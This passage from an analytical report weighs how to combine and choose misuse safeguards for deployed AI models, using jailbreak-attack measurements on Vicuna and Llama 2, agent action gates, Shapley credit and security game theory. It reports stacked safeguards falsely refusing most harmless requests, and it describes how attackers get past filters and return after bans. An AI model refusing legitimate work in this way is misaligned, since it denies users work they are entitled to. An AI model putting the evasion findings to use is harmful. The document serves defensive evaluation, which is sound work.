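When the first attacker targeted each safeguard separately, its successes were strongly correlated across safeguards, at 0.49 to 0.65 for the 15 pairs that exclude the guard model. But when Alotaibi and Ahmed ran the same attack repeatedly on Vicuna without any safeguard, the runs also correlated with each other, at 0.62 on average. No pair of safeguards exceeded this average by more than 0.03, which is well within the margin of error. The second attacker's results led to the same conclusion.

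Most of the correlation seems to come from the requests, because Vicuna answers some of them more readily than others. Adjusting for this reduced the average correlation across the 15 pairs from 0.59 to 0.17, so there is no good evidence that any two of these safeguards share a special weakness. The product rule still fails, because overlap matters even when it comes from some requests being easier than others, as in the invented example with a correlation of 0.64.

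Alotaibi and Ahmed also gave every safeguard the same 800 attack prompts. Two safeguards blocked none of them, and another two blocked 7 and 30. The two that blocked nothing had a correlation of exactly 1, but only because both always passed on Vicuna's own answer. A high correlation can therefore mean that two safeguards share a blind spot or that neither has any effect. A developer can tell these apart by testing the unprotected model on the same prompts.

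#### The assembled stack

With all seven safeguards, the first attacker succeeded in about 2% of attempts, roughly the same as with the guard model alone. Alotaibi and Ahmed therefore tested the other six together. The attacker succeeded in 57% of attempts against them, compared with 65% against the best of the six alone. None of the four pairs they tested did better than its stronger member alone.

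Alotaibi and Ahmed had estimated the success rate against all six safeguards together by counting the requests that succeeded against every safeguard when each was tested separately. This gave 47%, which was ten percentage points too low. Their estimates for the four pairs were also too low, by seven to nine points. They attribute the errors to interactions between the safeguards and conclude that separate tests give a best case for how well a combination will protect the model.

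The estimation method probably explains part of the gap. Attacks succeed partly by chance, so fewer requests will succeed in all of several separate runs than in a single run, even if the safeguards do nothing. If two runs on unprotected Vicuna each had a success rate of 74%, with a correlation of 0.62 between them, both would succeed on about 67% of requests. The two probes had blocked none of the attacks aimed at them, yet the estimate for the pair was also 67%. The real success rate against the pair was 75%, about the same as with no safeguard.

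Under the product rule, the six success rates multiply to 0.14, far below the measured 0.57, mostly because the rule counts Vicuna's own resistance six times. Each success rate already reflects the attacks that fail against Vicuna without any safeguard. Counting those failures once, and each safeguard only for the further reduction it achieved, gives about 0.64, which is much closer to the measured figure and slightly pessimistic.

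A developer could easily make the same mistake by testing the filter in front of a model that already refuses some requests. Refusal training is a separate safeguard in the example deployment, so the formula would count those refusals twice. The filter's 0.8 has to be the share of attacks that the filter would stop by itself.

#### False refusals

Interactions between safeguards are clearer in the false refusals. Alotaibi and Ahmed sent 100 harmless requests, written as counterparts to the harmful ones, to each version of the system. Vicuna alone refused 8 of them. At least one of the versions with a single safeguard refused 60. The version with the safeguards combined refused 83, including 23 that no single-safeguard version had refused. The requests were the same each time and no attacker was involved, so chance differences between attacks can't explain the gap.

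The likely cause is that the priming prompt and the perturbation safeguard affect each other, since both change how the model produces its answer. On a separate set of 400 harmless requests, the stack refused 398. A developer therefore can't predict a portfolio's false refusals by combining measurements of each safeguard, and should test the whole portfolio on legitimate traffic.

#### What carries over to frontier systems

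None of these figures is suitable for a frontier developer's matrix. Vicuna and Llama 2 are old and small, and five of the seven safeguards hardly slowed the first attacker. The stack also had no account monitoring or identity checks, and the study covered only single-exchange attacks. The refusal rates are far above the fraction of a percent that Cunningham and colleagues measured for Anthropic's filters on production traffic. However, those filters cover a narrow set of dangers, and ordinary traffic rarely resembles a harmful request.

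Automated graders judged whether each attack had succeeded, and their labels are also imperfect. One of the researchers rechecked 618 answers, mostly ones that were difficult for the graders, and counted 494 successes, compared with the graders' 402. Using the human labels where they existed didn't change the finding about pairs of safeguards.

The measurement method may not carry over either. Llama 2 refuses more readily than Vicuna, and the first attacker succeeded in only about 15% of attempts against it without any safeguard. The correlation between repeated attacks varied from 0.17 to 0.50, too widely for a useful comparison. All 300 attempts against the seven-safeguard stack failed. A well-protected frontier model would have the same problem, because the fewer attacks the safeguards miss, the harder it is to tell whether they miss the same ones.

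A safeguard's score probably depends on the attacker and on the model it protects, so a developer should attack the assembled system before relying on a score calculated from its parts.

### Combining different kinds of safeguard

Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, tested more recent models on the related task of deciding which of an AI agent's actions to block. An agent can take actions such as running a command that deletes a database, and some developers put gates in front of such actions. Yang compared a gate made of 174 fixed rules with four AI judges on 1,119 labelled actions, 560 of which should have been blocked.

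The rules missed 13.4% of those 560 actions and one of the judges missed 10.5%. Multiplying these rates predicts that both would miss 1.4% of the actions, and both actually missed 1.3%. For two judges that each missed 10.5%, the same calculation predicts 1.1%, but both missed 5.2%.

Yang converts such results into an equivalent number of independent layers by dividing the logarithm of the joint miss rate by the logarithm of the geometric mean of the layers' miss rates. For the two judges, this is ln 0.052 / ln 0.105, or about 1.3, so the second judge added roughly a third of an independent layer. Across all pairs, two judges equaled about 1.2 to 1.4 independent layers, and the rules plus a judge equaled 1.9 to 2.1. Using judges from different companies helped little.

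In the miss rates above, an action counts as caught if a gate refers it to a human for review, but in the ranges of 1.2 to 1.4 and 1.9 to 2.1 layers it counts as missed. This choice reversed five of Yang's conclusions. The same choice arises with monitoring, since a flag on a suspicious account stops nothing unless somebody acts on it.

A gate's accuracy when used by itself was a poor guide to what it would add to a stack. With referrals counted as misses, extra rules for cloud computing reduced the rule gate's miss rate from 13.9% to 11.1%, but every stack of three judges already caught everything the new rules caught. A developer who improves a safeguard may likewise raise its score in the matrix without stopping any more attacks.

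The result for mixed pairs is encouraging but limited. Yang found no correlation between the rules and the judges in the pooled data, but could not show that they are independent. On another team's data, where every gate missed most of the dangerous actions, the mixed pairs were only about halfway between complete overlap and independence. The rules also missed 53% of dangerous actions in an area they weren't written for. Nobody adapted their attacks to the gates, as a determined attacker would.

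If the pattern holds for misuse safeguards, refusal training and the filter are the pair most likely to overlap in the example deployment, because both judge the text of a request, while monitoring and verified access work on accounts. The filter portfolio's score of 0.95 against the novice is then probably too high. If refusal training and the filter had a correlation of 0.4, and verified access were still independent, the score would be 0.91.

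A developer can also look for overlap between safeguards before it has any data. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, do this for alignment techniques, which aim to stop AI systems from causing harm on their own. They consider ten techniques that each fail with probability 0.1. The chance that all ten fail together is one in ten billion if the failures are independent, but one in ten if they are perfectly correlated, in which case ten techniques are no safer than one.

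Dung and Mai then examine which of seven conditions would make each of seven real techniques fail. They find that three techniques that are easy to add to current training methods, including the widely used training on human feedback, share almost all their weaknesses. They conclude that researchers should often choose a technique that fails in different conditions from the rest, even if it is less reliable than one that fails in the same conditions.

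Their table is based on judgement and contains no probabilities, so it doesn't give a value for ρ. But a developer could make a similar table for misuse safeguards, with conditions such as a stolen login, a logging failure or a harmful project whose individual requests look innocent. If one condition defeats several safeguards, the developer should measure their joint miss rate before multiplying miss rates.

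### Dividing the credit among safeguards

A developer may also want to know how much each safeguard contributes to a portfolio's score, for instance to justify its cost. This contribution depends on the order in which the safeguards are added. Against the novice, the filter adds 0.8 if it is added first but 0.4 if it is added after refusal training. Refusal training adds 0.5 if it is added first and 0.1 if it is added after the filter.

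The Shapley value, a standard tool from the theory of cooperative games, averages a safeguard's contribution over all possible orders. Here the filter gets 0.6 and refusal training 0.3, which add up to the pair's score of 0.9. Wei and Wei (2025), in *An Anchor-and-Propagate Scheme for Certified O(n²) Computation of Shapley Vectors*, list the four conditions that only the Shapley value satisfies:

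- The credits add up to the total.
- Players who contribute equally get equal credit.
- A player who never contributes anything gets none.
- If two games are added together, so are each player's credits.

The number of orders grows very quickly with the number of safeguards, but there is a shortcut for games with the formula used here, which Wei and Wei study. A safeguard with effectiveness e gets credit equal to e times the integral, from t = 0 to t = 1, of the product of (1 − ft) over the other safeguards, where f is the effectiveness of each. In the filter portfolio against the novice, the filter's credit is 0.8 times the integral of (1 − 0.5t)², or about 0.467. Refusal training and verified access get about 0.242 each, which brings the total to 0.95, and logging gets nothing.

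That seems unfair to logging, since verified access can't work without it. The formula ignores this dependency, but the developer can include it by giving monitoring and verified access a score of 0 whenever logging is absent. For the monitoring portfolio against the criminal group, this changes the credits considerably:

| Safeguard | Credit without dependencies | Credit with dependencies |
|---|---|---|
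| Refusal training | 0.097 | 0.133 |
| Logging | 0 | 0.450 |
| Monitoring | 0.547 | 0.233 |
| Verified access | 0.277 | 0.103 |

Both columns add up to 0.92, apart from rounding, but logging goes from no credit to almost half. If the developer averaged only over orders in which logging comes first, logging would again get no credit. The Shapley value divides credit fairly within a given game, but the developer still has to decide which game describes the safeguards.

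Interactions between safeguards also make a combination harder to score. *Explainable Security Investment* (Ho, Zhang and Brucker, 2026) examines the Harsanyi dividend, which is the surplus that a combination produces beyond its parts. For refusal training and the filter against the novice, it is 0.9 − 0.5 − 0.8 = −0.4. Adding either safeguard to the other stops more attacks, but the negative dividend could suggest that they interfere with each other. The paper proposes a different measure, whose dividends are never negative when a combination significantly increases security.

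Another option is to divide up the logarithm of the miss rate. Under the product rule, the logarithm of a portfolio's miss rate is the sum of the logarithms of its members' miss rates, so the order in which safeguards are added no longer matters. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) uses a similar method to divide the increase in cyber risk from AI among four factors. One reason it gives is that ordinary Shapley values can give too little credit to necessary factors. With logarithms, the filter in the filter portfolio would get 54% of the credit against the novice, compared with 49% under the ordinary method.

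To decide whether verified access is worth its 3 units, the developer has to compare the portfolios with and without it, because these credits don't measure how much the score would fall if a safeguard were removed. Verified access has a credit of 0.242 in the filter portfolio against the novice, but removing it would lower the score only from 0.95 to 0.90. Against the criminal group, removing it would lower the score from 0.68 to 0.36.

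## Solving the game for one profile, the worst case and a mix of attacker types

Once the matrix is complete, the developer has to choose a row. Léveillé and Jaskolka call this step playing the game, which they describe as two-person, zero-sum and one-shot, meaning that each player chooses once. In their method, however, only the analyst chooses. The analyst guesses the attacker's profile and picks the portfolio that does best against it, which is a best reply to one assumed strategy. In a Nash equilibrium, the attacker's strategy is also a best reply to the analyst's, but the method includes no check for this.

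### How a profile selects a portfolio

A profile is a list of groups of columns, with the most likely targets first. Within a group, the analyst expects the attacker to go for each column equally. The analyst adds up each feasible portfolio's scores in the first group and keeps the portfolio with the highest total. If several portfolios tie, the analyst compares their totals in the second group, and so on. In symbols, let P₀ be the set of feasible portfolios and Oₖ the k-th group of columns. Then

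Pₖ = the portfolios p in Pₖ₋₁ with the largest Σ Eff(p, o), summed over the columns o in Oₖ.

The analyst recommends whatever remains after the last group.

Firebird, the invented financial system, has five combinations of controls that fit its budget. Their scores for confidentiality and integrity are as follows, with the lowest score in each row on the right:

| Combination | Controls added to input validation | Database confidentiality | Database integrity | Interface confidentiality | Interface integrity | Lowest |
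|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Combo 1 | None | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Combo 2 | Flow enforcement | 0.75 | 0.95 | 0.75 | 0.84 | 0.75 |
| Combo 3 | Least privilege | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.75 | 0.84 | 0.75 |
| Combo 4 | Access enforcement, least privilege | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.875 | 0.968 | 0.875 |
| Combo 5 | Flow enforcement, least privilege | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.875 | 0.872 | 0.872 |

The printed matrix also has two columns for availability. They contain only zeros, because Firebird's threat model lists no threats to availability and none of the controls protects it.

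Léveillé and Jaskolka try four profiles:

| Expected targets | Recommended combination |
|---|---|
| Confidentiality of database and interface equally | Combo 5 |
| Everything equally | Combo 5 |
| Interface confidentiality, then interface integrity | Combo 4 |
| Database integrity, then database confidentiality and interface integrity equally | Combo 5 |

When the attacker's first target is interface confidentiality, Combos 4 and 5 tie at 0.875, and Combo 4 wins because it scores higher for interface integrity. Lower priorities matter only after an exact tie. Ties are common when every rating comes from a five-step scale, but they would be rare with measured scores. If Combo 5 scored 0.876 for interface confidentiality, it would win, even though its score for interface integrity is almost 0.1 lower than Combo 4's. A developer who tests its safeguards and enters the measured figures would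 therefore, in practice, use only the first group of its profile.

Léveillé and Jaskolka report that Firebird's results were insensitive to the effectiveness values in a sensitivity analysis. This seems inconsistent with the result for the attacker profile that targets everything equally, where Combo 5 wins by only 3.647 to 3.643. Lowering the value of a Medium rating from 0.5 to 0.45 puts Combo 4 ahead.

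### The worst case in Firebird

An analyst who didn't want to guess the attacker's target could compare the lowest score in each row instead. The lowest score is 0.875 for Combo 4 and 0.872 for Combo 5, so the maximin choice is Combo 4, which the profile method recommends in only one of the four cases.

Combo 4's score for interface confidentiality is also a saddle point, since no combination does better in that column. The analyst therefore can't raise the guarantee above 0.875 by randomising. Mixing Combos 4 and 5 gives the same guarantee as long as Combo 4 has a probability of at least 1/32, but Combo 5 alone guarantees less.

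A gap of 0.003 has no practical importance because it is far smaller than the likely errors in the ratings. Combo 5 also takes less effort, 12 units against 14, so most analysts could reasonably choose it. But the equilibrium of a matrix doesn't depend on anyone's guess about the attacker, so a method whose recommendation changes with that guess must be computing something other than the equilibrium.

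The maximin rule fails when the availability columns are included, because every combination then guarantees 0 and the rule can't tell them apart. The profile method doesn't have this problem, since adding zeros to every total changes nothing. A developer using the maximin rule would face the same problem if it included a column for an attack that none of its safeguards can stop, such as misuse of a stolen copy of the model. It would have to leave that column out and deal with the threat by other means.

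### The case for profiles

Léveillé and Jaskolka chose profiles because they think game theory usually assumes too much, since players are supposed to know every available strategy, the probability of every move and all the payoffs. With a profile, analysts only need an informed guess about which parts of a system will attract attackers, based for instance on where critical information flows or which assets face the most threats. They also advise analysts to repeat the exercise with other profiles. In their later paper, they add that playing the game from the attacker's side would be unrealistic because attackers don't know the matrix.

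The maximin rule doesn't use probabilities, so these good reasons to avoid estimating them don't count against it. It also doesn't require a well-informed attacker, because its guarantee holds whatever the attacker knows or does. Using a profile, however, implicitly assigns probabilities. Adding up two columns and ignoring the rest gives the same ranking as assuming that the attacker is equally likely to choose either one and never chooses any other.

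The profile also conflicts with Léveillé and Jaskolka's own description of attackers, who "naturally prefer" assets with weak protection. In a profile, the attacker's targets stay the same whatever the analyst installs. If the analyst expects attacks on confidentiality and picks Combo 5, the weakest point is interface integrity. Léveillé and Jaskolka accept this risk because the expected attacker has no interest in integrity, but an attacker who looked for the weakest point would.

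A profile can work better when attackers can't change targets, perhaps because they lack the skill for anything else. The maximin rule gives a far-fetched attack as much influence as a common one. It also compares scores across columns, which makes sense only if a failure in one column is about as harmful as a failure in another.

### Three solutions for the example deployment

In the example deployment, the developer chooses between the filter portfolio and the monitoring portfolio. If it uses a profile and expects mainly novices, it picks the filter portfolio, which has the highest score in the novice column (0.95). There is no tie, so the criminal group doesn't affect the choice, and the developer would pick the filter portfolio even if it stopped no criminals.

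If the developer wants the best worst case from a definite choice, it picks the monitoring portfolio, which guarantees 0.80.

It can do better by randomising. To find the best probabilities, let xᵢ be the probability of portfolio i, Aᵢⱼ its effectiveness against column j, and v the guaranteed average effectiveness. The developer solves this linear program, a type of optimisation problem that computers solve quickly even when it is large:

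maximise v

subject to Σᵢ xᵢAᵢⱼ ≥ v for every column j,

Σᵢ xᵢ = 1 and every xᵢ ≥ 0.

Each inequality requires the mix to score at least v against one column, so v can't exceed the worst column's average. For the example deployment, let x be the probability of the filter portfolio. The constraints are

0.95x + 0.80(1 − x) ≥ v for the novice,

0.68x + 0.92(1 − x) ≥ v for the criminal group.

As in the earlier game with two attacks, v is highest where the two left sides are equal. This gives 0.39x = 0.12, or x = 4/13, and v = 11/13.

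| Method | Choice | Novice | Criminal group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Profile with novices first | Filter portfolio | 0.95 | 0.68 |
| Maximin, definite choice | Monitoring portfolio | 0.80 | 0.92 |
| Maximin, mixed strategy | Filter portfolio with probability 4/13, otherwise monitoring portfolio | 0.846 | 0.846 |

The mix lowers the worst-case miss rate to about 0.154, from 0.20 with the monitoring portfolio. This improvement holds only if attackers can't find out which portfolio they face, for example through repeated attempts.

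The mix may cost more than 10 units. Each portfolio costs 10, but the average is 10 only if the developer stops paying for a safeguard when it isn't in use, and monitoring staff, for example, need to be paid every month. A developer that had to pay for every safeguard all the time would spend 14 units, and could then run all of them. One extra unit of budget would be enough for portfolio 9, which combines the filter with monitoring and guarantees 0.87 without randomising. Randomising makes more sense for safeguards whose cost depends on use. For instance, the developer could assign each new account at random to one of the two portfolios, and pay for filtering and monitoring only on the accounts that receive them.

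### When the developer knows the mix of attackers

The maximin solutions assume nothing about how common each attacker type is. Suppose the developer knows that a share q of attack attempts come from novices and the rest from criminal groups, and that each type has only one kind of attack. Average effectiveness is then

0.95q + 0.68(1 − q) = 0.68 + 0.27q for the filter portfolio,

0.80q + 0.92(1 − q) = 0.92 − 0.12q for the monitoring portfolio.

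The filter portfolio is better when q is above 8/13, or about 62%. The developer has no reason to randomise, because a random mix of portfolios scores a weighted average of their scores, which can't exceed the best one. This holds for any number of portfolios and types as long as each type has a single attack.

| Share of novices | Filter portfolio | Monitoring portfolio | Maximin mix |
|---|---|---|---|
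| 30% | 0.761 | 0.884 | 0.846 |
| 50% | 0.815 | 0.860 | 0.846 |
| 8/13 | 0.846 | 0.846 | 0.846 |
| 80% | 0.896 | 0.824 | 0.846 |

When 80% of attackers are novices, the maximin mix scores 0.05 lower than the filter portfolio, but its score doesn't fall if the 80% estimate is wrong.

The share at which the two portfolios tie is also the worst one for the developer. If it always knows q and picks the better portfolio, its score is the larger of 0.68 + 0.27q and 0.92 − 0.12q. This is lowest where the two lines cross, at q = 8/13, and the score there is 11/13, exactly what the mixed strategy guarantees. The minimax theorem says that the two figures always agree in a finite zero-sum game:

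max over x of min over q of Σᵢⱼ xᵢAᵢⱼqⱼ = min over q of max over x of Σᵢⱼ xᵢAᵢⱼqⱼ.

On the left, the developer chooses its probabilities x before facing the worst distribution of attackers, and on the right, it chooses them after seeing the distribution. A developer that plays the maximin mix is therefore as safe as one that knows the distribution but faces the worst possible one. But knowing that 8/13 is the worst case doesn't tell the developer how to mix, because both portfolios are equally good there, so it has to solve the linear program for x to get the 4/13.

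Estimating q from records of past attacks is hard because a developer mostly sees the attempts it stops. Suppose novices make 55% of attempts and the developer uses the filter portfolio, which stops 95% of novices' attempts but only 68% of criminals'. Novices then account for 63% of the stopped attempts. That is above the threshold of 62%, so the developer would wrongly conclude that it had chosen the better portfolio. The monitoring portfolio would stop about 85% of all attempts, compared with about 83% for the filter portfolio. The developer can correct the count by dividing each type's stopped attempts by the portfolio's effectiveness against that type, if it trusts the scores and can tell the types apart.

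The calculation also treats all successful attacks as equally harmful. If a criminal group's success does k times as much harm as a novice's, the filter portfolio is better only when novices outnumber criminal groups by more than 1.6k to 1. With k = 10, novices would have to make up more than about 94% of attackers. The worst-case solution also changes once k reaches 2.5, because the monitoring portfolio alone then minimises the worst expected harm per attempt and randomising no longer helps. A rough estimate of harm may therefore matter more to the choice than a precise estimate of q.

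### Types that choose among several attacks

Real attackers usually have more than one option. Suppose the criminal group can either run its campaign or send a carefully disguised single request. Against the disguised request, let refusal training score 0.2, the filter 0.6, monitoring 0.2 and verified access 0.5, all invented like the other scores. The product rule then gives:

| Portfolio | Novice | Criminal group, campaign | Criminal group, single request |
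|---|---|---|---|
| Filter | 0.95 | 0.68 | 0.84 |
| Monitoring | 0.80 | 0.92 | 0.68 |

The developer knows how common each type is, but each type chooses the attack that works best against the developer's mix. Let qₜ be the share of type t, and Aₜᵢⱼ the effectiveness of portfolio i against that type's attack j. The linear program needs one guaranteed value vₜ for each type:

maximise Σₜ qₜvₜ

subject to Σᵢ xᵢAₜᵢⱼ ≥ vₜ for every type t and every attack j that type t can use,

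Σᵢ xᵢ = 1 and every xᵢ ≥ 0.

The program makes each vₜ as large as the constraints allow, so vₜ equals the mix's effectiveness against type t's best attack. With only one type, the program is the maximin program again. If every type has only one attack, it reduces to the weighted average from before.

If half the attackers are novices and half are criminal groups, the solution is to use the filter portfolio with probability 0.6. The mix scores 0.89 against novices and 0.776 against either of the criminals' attacks, for an average of 0.833. The filter portfolio alone would score 0.815, because the criminals would all run campaigns, and the monitoring portfolio alone would score 0.74, because they would all send single requests. Randomising helps here even though the developer knows the distribution of types, since it stops the criminals from picking the attack that suits a known portfolio.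 When novices make up more than 8/13 of attackers, the filter portfolio alone is best again, because its gain against novices outweighs its loss against campaigns.

This program stays small as types are added. Five types with ten attacks each need 50 constraints, one per attack. A single matrix for the whole game would need 100,000 columns, one for every combination of the five types' choices.

### Types with aims of their own

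The small program works because each attacker type wants the opposite of what the developer wants. In a general Bayesian Stackelberg game, the defender knows only the probability of each type, and each type has its own payoffs, so an attacker may prefer an attack that does the defender less harm, for example because it pays better.

With a single attacker type, the defender can still solve the problem quickly. For each attack, it uses a linear program to find its best mix among those that lead the attacker to choose that attack, then takes the best of these mixes. With several types, the defender has to consider which combination of attacks to induce, and the number of combinations grows exponentially with the number of types. Vincent Conitzer and Tuomas Sandholm showed in 2006 that finding the best commitment is then NP-hard.

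*Playing Games for Security* (Paruchuri, Pearce and colleagues, 2008) presents DOBSS, an exact algorithm that became the core of the ARMOR software at Los Angeles airport. Researchers had often handled several attacker types with the Harsanyi transformation, which converts the game into one with a single attacker whose every action specifies what each type would do. The number of columns in the payoff table then grows exponentially with the number of types. DOBSS avoids the transformation by keeping a separate payoff table for each type and solving one mixed-integer program, a linear program in which some variables must be whole numbers.

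For each type t and attack j, DOBSS has a variable zₜⱼ that equals 1 if the type chooses the attack and 0 if it doesn't. If Cₜᵢⱼ is the attacker's own payoff and aₜ the best payoff that type t can get, the central constraint is

0 ≤ aₜ − Σᵢ xᵢCₜᵢⱼ ≤ (1 − zₜⱼ)M,

where M is a very large number. The left half says that no attack pays more than aₜ. When zₜⱼ is 1, the right half becomes 0, so the chosen attack must pay exactly aₜ. When zₜⱼ is 0, M makes the right half so large that it rules nothing out. Together they ensure that each type picks an attack that is best for itself. The program then maximises the defender's average payoff given those choices. Paruchuri and colleagues prove that treating the types separately gives the same optimum as the transformed game. The problem remains NP-hard, however, because a solver may have to search through many patterns of zeros and ones.

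In the zero-sum program, the developer doesn't need these yes-or-no variables, because the attacker's best attack is the one against which the safeguards are least effective, and the inequalities for vₜ already account for it. When the payoffs aren't zero-sum, a small change in the defender's probabilities can make an attacker switch to an attack that is much better or worse for the defender, so the defender's payoff can jump. Assuming zero-sum payoffs makes the calculation much easier, but the developer has to believe that every attacker type prefers whichever attack the safeguards stop least often.

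### One large game or many small ones

Equilibrium calculations for security budgets are older than Léveillé and Jaskolka's method. Panaousis, Fielder and colleagues (2014), in *Cybersecurity games and investments*, combined small games with a knapsack problem, and the same researchers later compared this hybrid with two alternatives. They had small and medium-sized companies in mind, whose attackers use tools that anyone can buy. A target is a vulnerability at a particular depth in the company's network, where greater depth means more confidential data. If a control runs at level l, the expected loss at target t is

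S(l, t) = I(t) × T(t) × (1 − E(l, t)),

where I is the damage from a successful attack, T the threat to that target, which may reflect how often attackers try it, and E the control's effectiveness. Controls also have indirect costs, such as slower systems, lower staff morale and retraining. For an AI developer, false refusals would belong here.

The three methods differ in how much of the problem they treat as a game:

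- In the full game, each row is an affordable package that sets a level for every control, and each column is a target. The defender plays the equilibrium mix of packages.
- In the hybrid, each control has its own small game, in which the defender chooses among levels and the attacker among targets. A knapsack algorithm then chooses one of these solutions for each control, so that the weakest target is as well protected as the budget allows.
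- The pure knapsack also protects the weakest target, but it uses each control at one definite level.

*Comparing Decision Support Approaches for Cyber Security Investment* (Fielder, Panaousis and colleagues, 2015) tested the three methods on seven controls and twelve vulnerabilities at three depths. The full game generally protected the weakest target best at low budgets. At high budgets only the hybrid covered that target fully, and for budgets between 27 and 32 the full game did worse than both other methods. The journal version, *Decision support approaches for cyber security investment* (Fielder, Panaousis and colleagues, 2016), used thirteen vulnerabilities. The full game was again generally best at low budgets, but all three methods eventually levelled off at similar values.

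The full game's poor results in the 2015 comparison look odd, since every package open to the pure knapsack is also a row in the full game. The likely reason is that the comparison measured only damage at the weakest target, while the full game also counted indirect costs and so left out some protection that would have caused too much disruption. The hybrid counts indirect costs only inside the small games, so its knapsack stage buys more protection. The two methods therefore solve different problems, and a developer that cares about false refusals might prefer the full game's answer.

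Without indirect costs, the hybrid and the pure knapsack gave identical results, and the full game was never worse than either. The example deployment also has no indirect costs, so the solution to each safeguard's own game would be full strength. The knapsack would then select the monitoring portfolio, which guarantees 0.80, while solving the full game gives a mix that guarantees 0.846. Solving the small games separately can't produce that mix because it depends on how the filter and monitoring make up for each other's weaknesses.

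The full game's solutions are also harder to carry out. At a budget of 18, the 2015 solution mixes four packages with probabilities of 0.23, 0.355, 0.413 and 0.001. Fielder and colleagues suggest reading such probabilities as shares of the company's devices, with the strictest level on the most important ones. In their vulnerability-scanning example, a probability of 0.3 for real-time scanning means scanning the most important 30% of devices in real time and the rest at regular intervals. This is sensible, but it is no longer a mixed strategy, because an attacker who targets a less important device knows that it gets only regular scans. The equilibrium guarantee therefore doesn't apply. To keep it, the company would have to choose the devices at random, just as an AI developer would have to choose accounts at random.

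The size of the game is a more serious obstacle. Fielder and colleagues also built a larger case with 27 controls and 36 attacks, for which the full game would have had about 10¹⁵ rows. They used the hybrid instead and compared the results with Cyber Essentials, the British government's list of five basic protections for companies. The hybrid selected four of the five with a small budget and all five with a larger one. This agreement only weakly supports the method, because the first four protections cover every attack in the case to some degree, and a much simpler rule might well have picked them too.

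At the highest budget, cutting the indirect costs to a tenth of their original values raised the number of controls the hybrid recommended from 9 to 14. A developer's choice of safeguards may be similarly sensitive to the weight it gives to false refusals.

### Matrices too large to write out

If a developer only wants a definite portfolio, it can sometimes find the best worst case without listing the rows. *Structured but Fragile* (Malacaria and Zhang, 2026) shows how to do this for multi-step attacks. It represents the steps as a network, and the attacker takes the path with the highest chance of success, which is the product of the chances at each step. The defender chooses the controls within budget that make this highest chance as low as possible. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, and the problem becomes a single mixed-integer program. Solvers typically take under four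 minutes on networks with 20,000 nodes.

Malacaria and Zhang used such solutions to test whether large language models could choose security controls. The models often came close to the optimum when the prompt described the network explicitly, but they became less reliable as networks grew more complex. When judging portfolios that others had chosen, they rated a poor one much higher if it was called "optimal". A developer that asks a model to choose its safeguards should therefore check the answer with a solver.

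The double oracle method is the usual way to find a mixed strategy when the matrix is very large. The developer starts with a few portfolios and a few attacks and solves that small game with the linear program. It then searches all feasible portfolios for the best reply to the attacker's current mix, and all attacks for the attacker's best reply to the developer's current mix. If either search finds an improvement, the developer adds the new row or column and solves again. If neither does, the two current mixes are an equilibrium of the full matrix, because no portfolio or attack outside the small game would do better. In the worst case the small game grows into the full one, but it often stays far smaller. In the example deployment, the developer could start with the filter portfolio and the novice. The attacker's best reply is the criminal group's campaign, and the developer's best reply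 to that is the monitoring portfolio. The method then stops at the 4/13 mix, having used two of the eight feasible portfolios.

The hard part is searching for the best portfolio against a given mix of attacks. CSAT, Léveillé and Jaskolka's software, already runs a very similar search, for the combination with the highest total effectiveness on a chosen set of targets. If it could weight those targets unequally, an analyst could use it inside the double oracle method. The profile would then change each round in response to the analyst's mix, and the final result would be an equilibrium.

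## Attackers who probe, retry and change

The developer guesses each attacker profile once, and the equilibrium calculations assume that each attacker makes a single attempt, using an attack already in the matrix. These assumptions suit an airport checkpoint fairly well, but people who misuse an AI model can send thousands of requests, open another account after a ban and copy methods that others found.

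### Who misuses deployed models

Most of the public evidence comes from developers' own threat reports. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (June 2025) describes ten cases, including a likely scam in Cambodia, comment spam apparently from the Philippines, deceptive employment schemes, and covert influence attempts with possible links to Russia and Iran. Scams and influence operations also make up most of the cases in OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026). Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers December 2025 to August 2026, adds suspected state-sponsored hackers, commercial spyware vendors and politically motivated individuals.

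Anthropic concludes that investigators can no longer reliably use an operation's sophistication to infer what type of attacker is behind it. One French-speaking activist used Claude to attack European political parties, media and think tanks, and took about 140,000 records that included people's political opinions. Two members of a Chinese-speaking espionage group that targeted roughly fifty organisations were undergraduates.

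*Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) analysed 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. About 69% had used the model to develop tools such as malware, but only 6.5% had used it to move through a network after breaking in. The most common techniques changed little during the year, which gives some support for a fixed profile.

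The risk ratings changed much more. Guru and colleagues scored each account on the attacker's intent and skill, the model's contribution and the likely harm. The share of accounts rated medium risk or higher rose from 33% in the first half of the year to 56% in the second. Technical skill correlated at only 0.28 with the rest of the score, so a developer that sorts attackers mainly by skill, as in the example deployment, may do a poor job of identifying the dangerous ones.

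#### Attackers who are missing from the data

These reports cover only attackers whom somebody noticed. Anthropic finds cases through detection tools, its enforcement team, intelligence partners and public sources, according to its *Threat Intelligence*. Guru and colleagues then kept only the accounts with enough detail to classify, and Anthropic chose the cases in its 2026 report for being notable and novel rather than typical. A developer may also see only part of an operation, since attackers sometimes use different models at different stages, according to OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026).

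The bias affects trends as well as totals. Guru and colleagues acknowledge that better detection may have contributed to the rise in risk, and in principle it could explain the whole rise. If Anthropic had become about two and a half times better at catching and documenting riskier accounts, relative to low-risk ones, the share of riskier accounts would have risen from 33% to 56% without any change in the attackers. That would be a large improvement in six months, so the attackers probably did change, but nobody can tell from these data by how much. Guru and colleagues also point to a shift towards techniques that attackers use inside a victim's network, but this evidence comes from the same accounts and has the same bias.

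Reports of no misuse are just as hard to interpret. In its 2026 report, Anthropic found only one case of misuse involving its most capable models, Fable and Mythos. It was distillation, which means training another model on a model's answers. The safeguards may have stopped or deterred other attackers, or some attackers may have escaped notice.

#### What attackers do after a ban

Some attackers come back. OpenAI's October 2025 edition of *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* describes the return of a probably Russian influence operation. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) describes groups that pool accounts from several AI companies, and others that try to automate account registration so that a ban does little to disrupt them.

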